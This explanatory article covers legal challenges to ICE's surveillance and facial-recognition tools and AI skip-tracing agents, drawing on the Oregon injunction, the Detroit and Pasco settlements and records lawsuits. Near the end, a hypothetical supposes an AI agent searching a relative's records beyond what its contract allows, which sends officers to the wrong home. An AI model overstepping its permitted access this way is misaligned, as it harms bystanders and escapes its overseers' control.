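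Officers seem to have a low opinion of ELITE's accuracy. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* reports that Kasubhai's opinion of 27 February 2026 cites testimony that the tool's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". The testimony gives an impression rather than a measured error rate, but it was sworn and concerned the tool in use. ELITE's map shows people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean any earlier contact with the immigration system, including by people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens. Even a correct address could therefore lead officers to someone they had no right to arrest.

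In Woodburn, the Portland field office sent officers to an apartment complex on the basis of "intelligence". One officer called it "target rich" in a group chat because the owners of several vehicles there had a criminal or immigration connection. Officers read out licence plates at random for a colleague to look up. They saw a man get into a white van, found its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving. The team later suggested the van might be involved in smuggling or trafficking, a suggestion the judge called unfounded and pretextual.

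An officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial-recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person. Another officer testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

### What the Oregon order restrains

US immigration law lets an officer arrest someone without a warrant only if the officer has reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officer can get one. Kasubhai found that ICE officers in Oregon had a practice of making these arrests without considering whether the person was likely to escape. He treated this practice as a final decision by the agency, which courts can block under the Administrative Procedure Act. In a passage that ACLU of Ohio (2026) quoted in another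 case, he wrote that the practice was "not tentative or interlocutory", meaning that ICE had settled on it.

The preliminary injunction in *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* bars warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon unless the arresting officer first finds probable cause that the particular person is likely to escape. ICE must also document these arrests and report on them every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

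The injunction does not ban any software. Officers in Oregon may still pick an apartment complex from ELITE's map, look up the cars parked there, and arrest anyone for whom they have a valid warrant. ICE officials, not judges, sign these warrants. The injunction might make AI agents more useful to ICE, because a warrant must name a person and a skip-tracing agent starts with a list of names.

On 2 November 2026, Kasubhai ruled that ICE had repeatedly violated the injunction. OPB's *This is sloppy work* (2026) reports that an officer, J.G., wrote in an arrest report that he knew a man's immigration status before stopping him in Medford, but admitted in court that this was untrue. The judge found that J.G. had lied to make it look as if the arrest was based on a warrant. Many other arrest reports used nearly identical language, and one placed an Oregon arrest in California.

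The government had counted 13 arrests without a proper warrant, but Kasubhai found "significantly more" between February and August. A single team that met a target of eight arrests a day would make more than 13 arrests in two days, though it might have warrants for some of them.

ICE must now give the plaintiffs' lawyers all its arrest documents, plus body-camera footage of arrests from 1 September onwards. These records could reveal more about the software, because an officer testified that colleagues had used licence-plate readers to identify people in two of the arrests.

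The case is ongoing. Kasubhai certified it as a class action in June 2026, and in August he denied the government's motions to pause or dismiss it. The government has filed two appeals. In September, he rejected its argument that a law-enforcement privilege allowed it to withhold documents, partly because a confidentiality order already protected sensitive information. He also allowed questioning under oath about missing documents and data from J.B., the officer who had described ELITE.

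Other judges have had similar trouble getting ICE to comply. After a lawsuit in Chicago, ICE agreed to issue a nationwide policy on warrantless arrests, according to a Colorado court opinion published by FindLaw. A judge later found that ICE had broken that 2022 settlement in 22 of 26 arrests, the Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports. Lawyers had challenged these arrests, so they aren't a random sample.

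In May 2026, a Colorado judge ruled that officials had "materially violated" a similar injunction and barred officers from making warrantless arrests until they had been trained on it, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). A court in Washington, D.C., also had to issue a second order to enforce its first, according to ACLU of D.C. Enforcing an injunction seems to require lawyers to keep checking arrests after they have won, which they can do using regular reports and arrest files.

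### Settlements in Detroit and Pasco County

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches after a facial-recognition search. He sued the city, which settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. Police may not arrest someone based solely on a match, or on a match followed by a photo lineup. They also may not put a person in a lineup because of a match unless other evidence connects that person to the crime. Officers must receive training on the technology's errors, and a court can enforce the settlement for four years.

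Detroit police also agreed to review every case since 2017 in which they used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant, and to tell prosecutors about any arrest that lacked independent evidence. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against Williams long before, so his criminal case could not have led to such a review. An agency that uses an AI agent could review its past cases in the same way only if its files show which addresses came from the agent.

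The settlement let Detroit keep using facial recognition, but critics of the sheriff's software in Pasco County, Florida, won more. Starting in 2011, the sheriff's office scored people, largely on their arrest histories, to predict who would commit crimes. Deputies repeatedly visited them at home, questioned their relatives, and cited families for violations such as uncut grass. A former deputy told the Tampa Bay Times that the instruction was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue".

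Four people, three of them parents of people on the list, sued in 2021. In December 2024, the sheriff's office agreed to pay $105,000 and admitted that the programme had violated constitutional rights. The office said it had already stopped using the programme, so the settlement's main achievement was the admission, which may discourage other sheriffs from trying similar programmes.

The plaintiffs in both places knew that police had singled them out. A detective mentioned a computer while questioning Williams, and police visited the Pasco families repeatedly. Someone whom an AI agent locates may see officers at the door without learning that an agent was used.

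### What the records suits have produced

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for records and sue if it doesn't provide them in time. The requester doesn't have to show any personal harm. Just Futures Law, an immigrant-rights group, has sued ICE and DHS for records about ICE's Palantir tools, including ELITE. 404 Media reports that the group wants contracts, training material, agreements with other agencies, and ICE's messages with the company. In July 2026, American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for records on the administration's use of Palantir tools.

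Neither suit appears to have made any ELITE records public so far. In September, *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) still listed the tool's precise data sources, accuracy, contractual status and human-review safeguards as unknown. IBTimes UK reports a $29.9 million contract for ELITE that started in September 2025, but ICE was already using the tool that June. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues couldn't tell whether ICE had bought it separately or as part of a broader Palantir system. A copy of the contract might show how ICE bought it, which affects whether the agency should have invited competing bids.

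Missing records also make other lawsuits harder to bring. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues suggest that ELITE may fall under the federal rules on computer matching, but they acknowledge that too little is public to say whether it is a "matching program." The argument may also fail because those rules mostly concern benefits.

Leaks and insiders have so far revealed more than records requests. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) draws on interviews with five ICE officials, who said ELITE comes installed on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said new recruits could open it before passing a full background check. Loftus also reported that the government had never published a privacy assessment for the tool.

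Court filings in a lawsuit that several states brought over Medicaid data showed that ICE had received data on millions of people that it wasn't supposed to have, and had shared it with Palantir, according to Joffe-Block (2026), in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*. Unlike someone requesting public records, the states could ask a judge to restrict what ICE did with the data.

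Public-records suits can get agencies to release documents. 404 Media sued ICE and published documents it obtained about a $2 million spyware contract. But agencies may withhold some details of investigative techniques and companies' trade secrets, and a suit cannot obtain an error rate that ICE never calculated.

### Where a claim over a wrong address stops

In the invented case of Mark Doyle, an AI agent followed his sister Anna's car to the home of her boyfriend, Luis Ortega, at 57 Hill Street. Suppose Ortega answers the door and steps outside. He came to the United States on a student visa that has since expired. When he tells the officers this, they arrest him without a warrant.

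Anna probably doesn't know that the agent searched her records, so she is unlikely to sue. Merely suspecting it would not be enough. In 2013, the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to foreign-intelligence surveillance because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was monitoring them.

The Court has also limited lawsuits over files that nobody outside a company has seen. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), it ruled that 6,332 people whom a credit company had wrongly flagged as possible terrorists could not sue over the flags, because the company hadn't shared those flags with anyone. The vendor did send Anna's name to ICE, so the ruling might not block her lawsuit, but she would first have to find out that her name was sent.

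Ortega knows that officers came to his home but not why. His first case will probably be in immigration court, where he has very little formal discovery and no right to a government-paid lawyer. In *INS v. Lopez-Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that immigration judges generally don't have to exclude evidence from an unlawful arrest. It left open a possible exception for egregious violations by officers, but an honest mistake about an address is unlikely to qualify.

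ICE can usually prove its case with its own record of the visa or with the officer's arrest report, the same form that J.G. falsified. Immigration judges normally accept that form as reliable unless something casts doubt on it. The judge doesn't have to ask how officers found Ortega's house to decide whether he may stay in the country.

A habeas petition might free Ortega sooner. OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025) reports that after ICE stopped a van of farmworkers in Woodburn, a judge ordered the release of a 22-year-old woman because the period for holding her under an old removal order had expired. But a habeas judge examines whether the detention is lawful, and the case usually ends when the person is released, so Ortega would get neither compensation nor an explanation of the address.

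If Hill Street is in Oregon, he already belongs to the class in the M-J-M-A- case, because the officers didn't consider whether he was likely to escape. In most other places, he would have to file a new lawsuit. To get an injunction, he would also have to show that ICE was likely to do the same thing to him again. The Supreme Court applied that requirement in 1983 to a man whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop.

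Congress has also made class actions harder by barring lower courts from issuing class-wide injunctions against the operation of certain parts of immigration law, including the part on arrests with a warrant. The rule on warrantless arrests is in a different part, so Kasubhai was free to act. People whom ICE arrested with valid warrants at badly researched addresses would probably have to sue individually.

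Ortega could try to sue the officers personally. In 1971, the Supreme Court allowed a man to seek damages from federal narcotics officers who had searched his home without a warrant, but it has since refused almost every attempt to extend that decision. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), it rejected a claim by an innkeeper who said a Border Patrol officer had used excessive force against him on his property. Ortega's claim would also require extending the 1971 decision, so it would almost certainly fail.

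He would have a better chance against local police. A federal civil-rights law lets people sue state and local officials who violate the Constitution, and Williams and the Pasco families relied on it. Officers can still claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. Courts have decided so little about AI agents that an officer could plausibly argue no such rule existed.

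States can remove that defence from claims under their own laws, as Colorado did in 2020. Ruby Johnson, the Denver woman whose home a SWAT team searched because of a phone signal, sued under the Colorado law. In March 2024, a jury awarded her $3.76 million.

Ortega's best claim for money is probably against the United States, under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The nearest precedent is a lawsuit over a 2017 raid in which FBI officers broke into the wrong house in Atlanta, set off a stun grenade and held a family at gunpoint. The officer in charge said his GPS device had misdirected him, but he had thrown it away before anyone could check. In 2025, the Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit but told a lower court to reconsider whether an exception for discretionary decisions protected the government.

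That exception could affect the two parts of Ortega's claim differently. He could argue that the arrest was unlawful because a statute limits when officers may arrest someone without a warrant, leaving them less discretion. If he complained about the address, the government would reply that deciding how thoroughly to check a lead is a matter of judgement. The Act also excludes mistakes by independent contractors, so the government could blame the vendor.

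Ortega could sue the vendor for negligence under state law once he learned its name. The vendor would answer that its file was about Mark Doyle and that ICE officers made their own decision to arrest Ortega. It could also claim the protection that contractors have when they follow lawful government instructions.

That defence fails if the vendor ignored its instructions. If the contract required an officer's approval before the agent looked up a relative, the log would show that the agent had searched for Anna without that approval. This evidence would probably help Ortega more than proof that the address was a poor guess.

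He might file a records request to get that log. ICE could give him his own arrest report, but the file that officers followed to Hill Street is in Mark Doyle's name, and ICE could withhold it to protect Mark's privacy. The log may exist only on the vendor's servers. Unless the contract gives ICE control of the log, ICE can answer that it has no such record.
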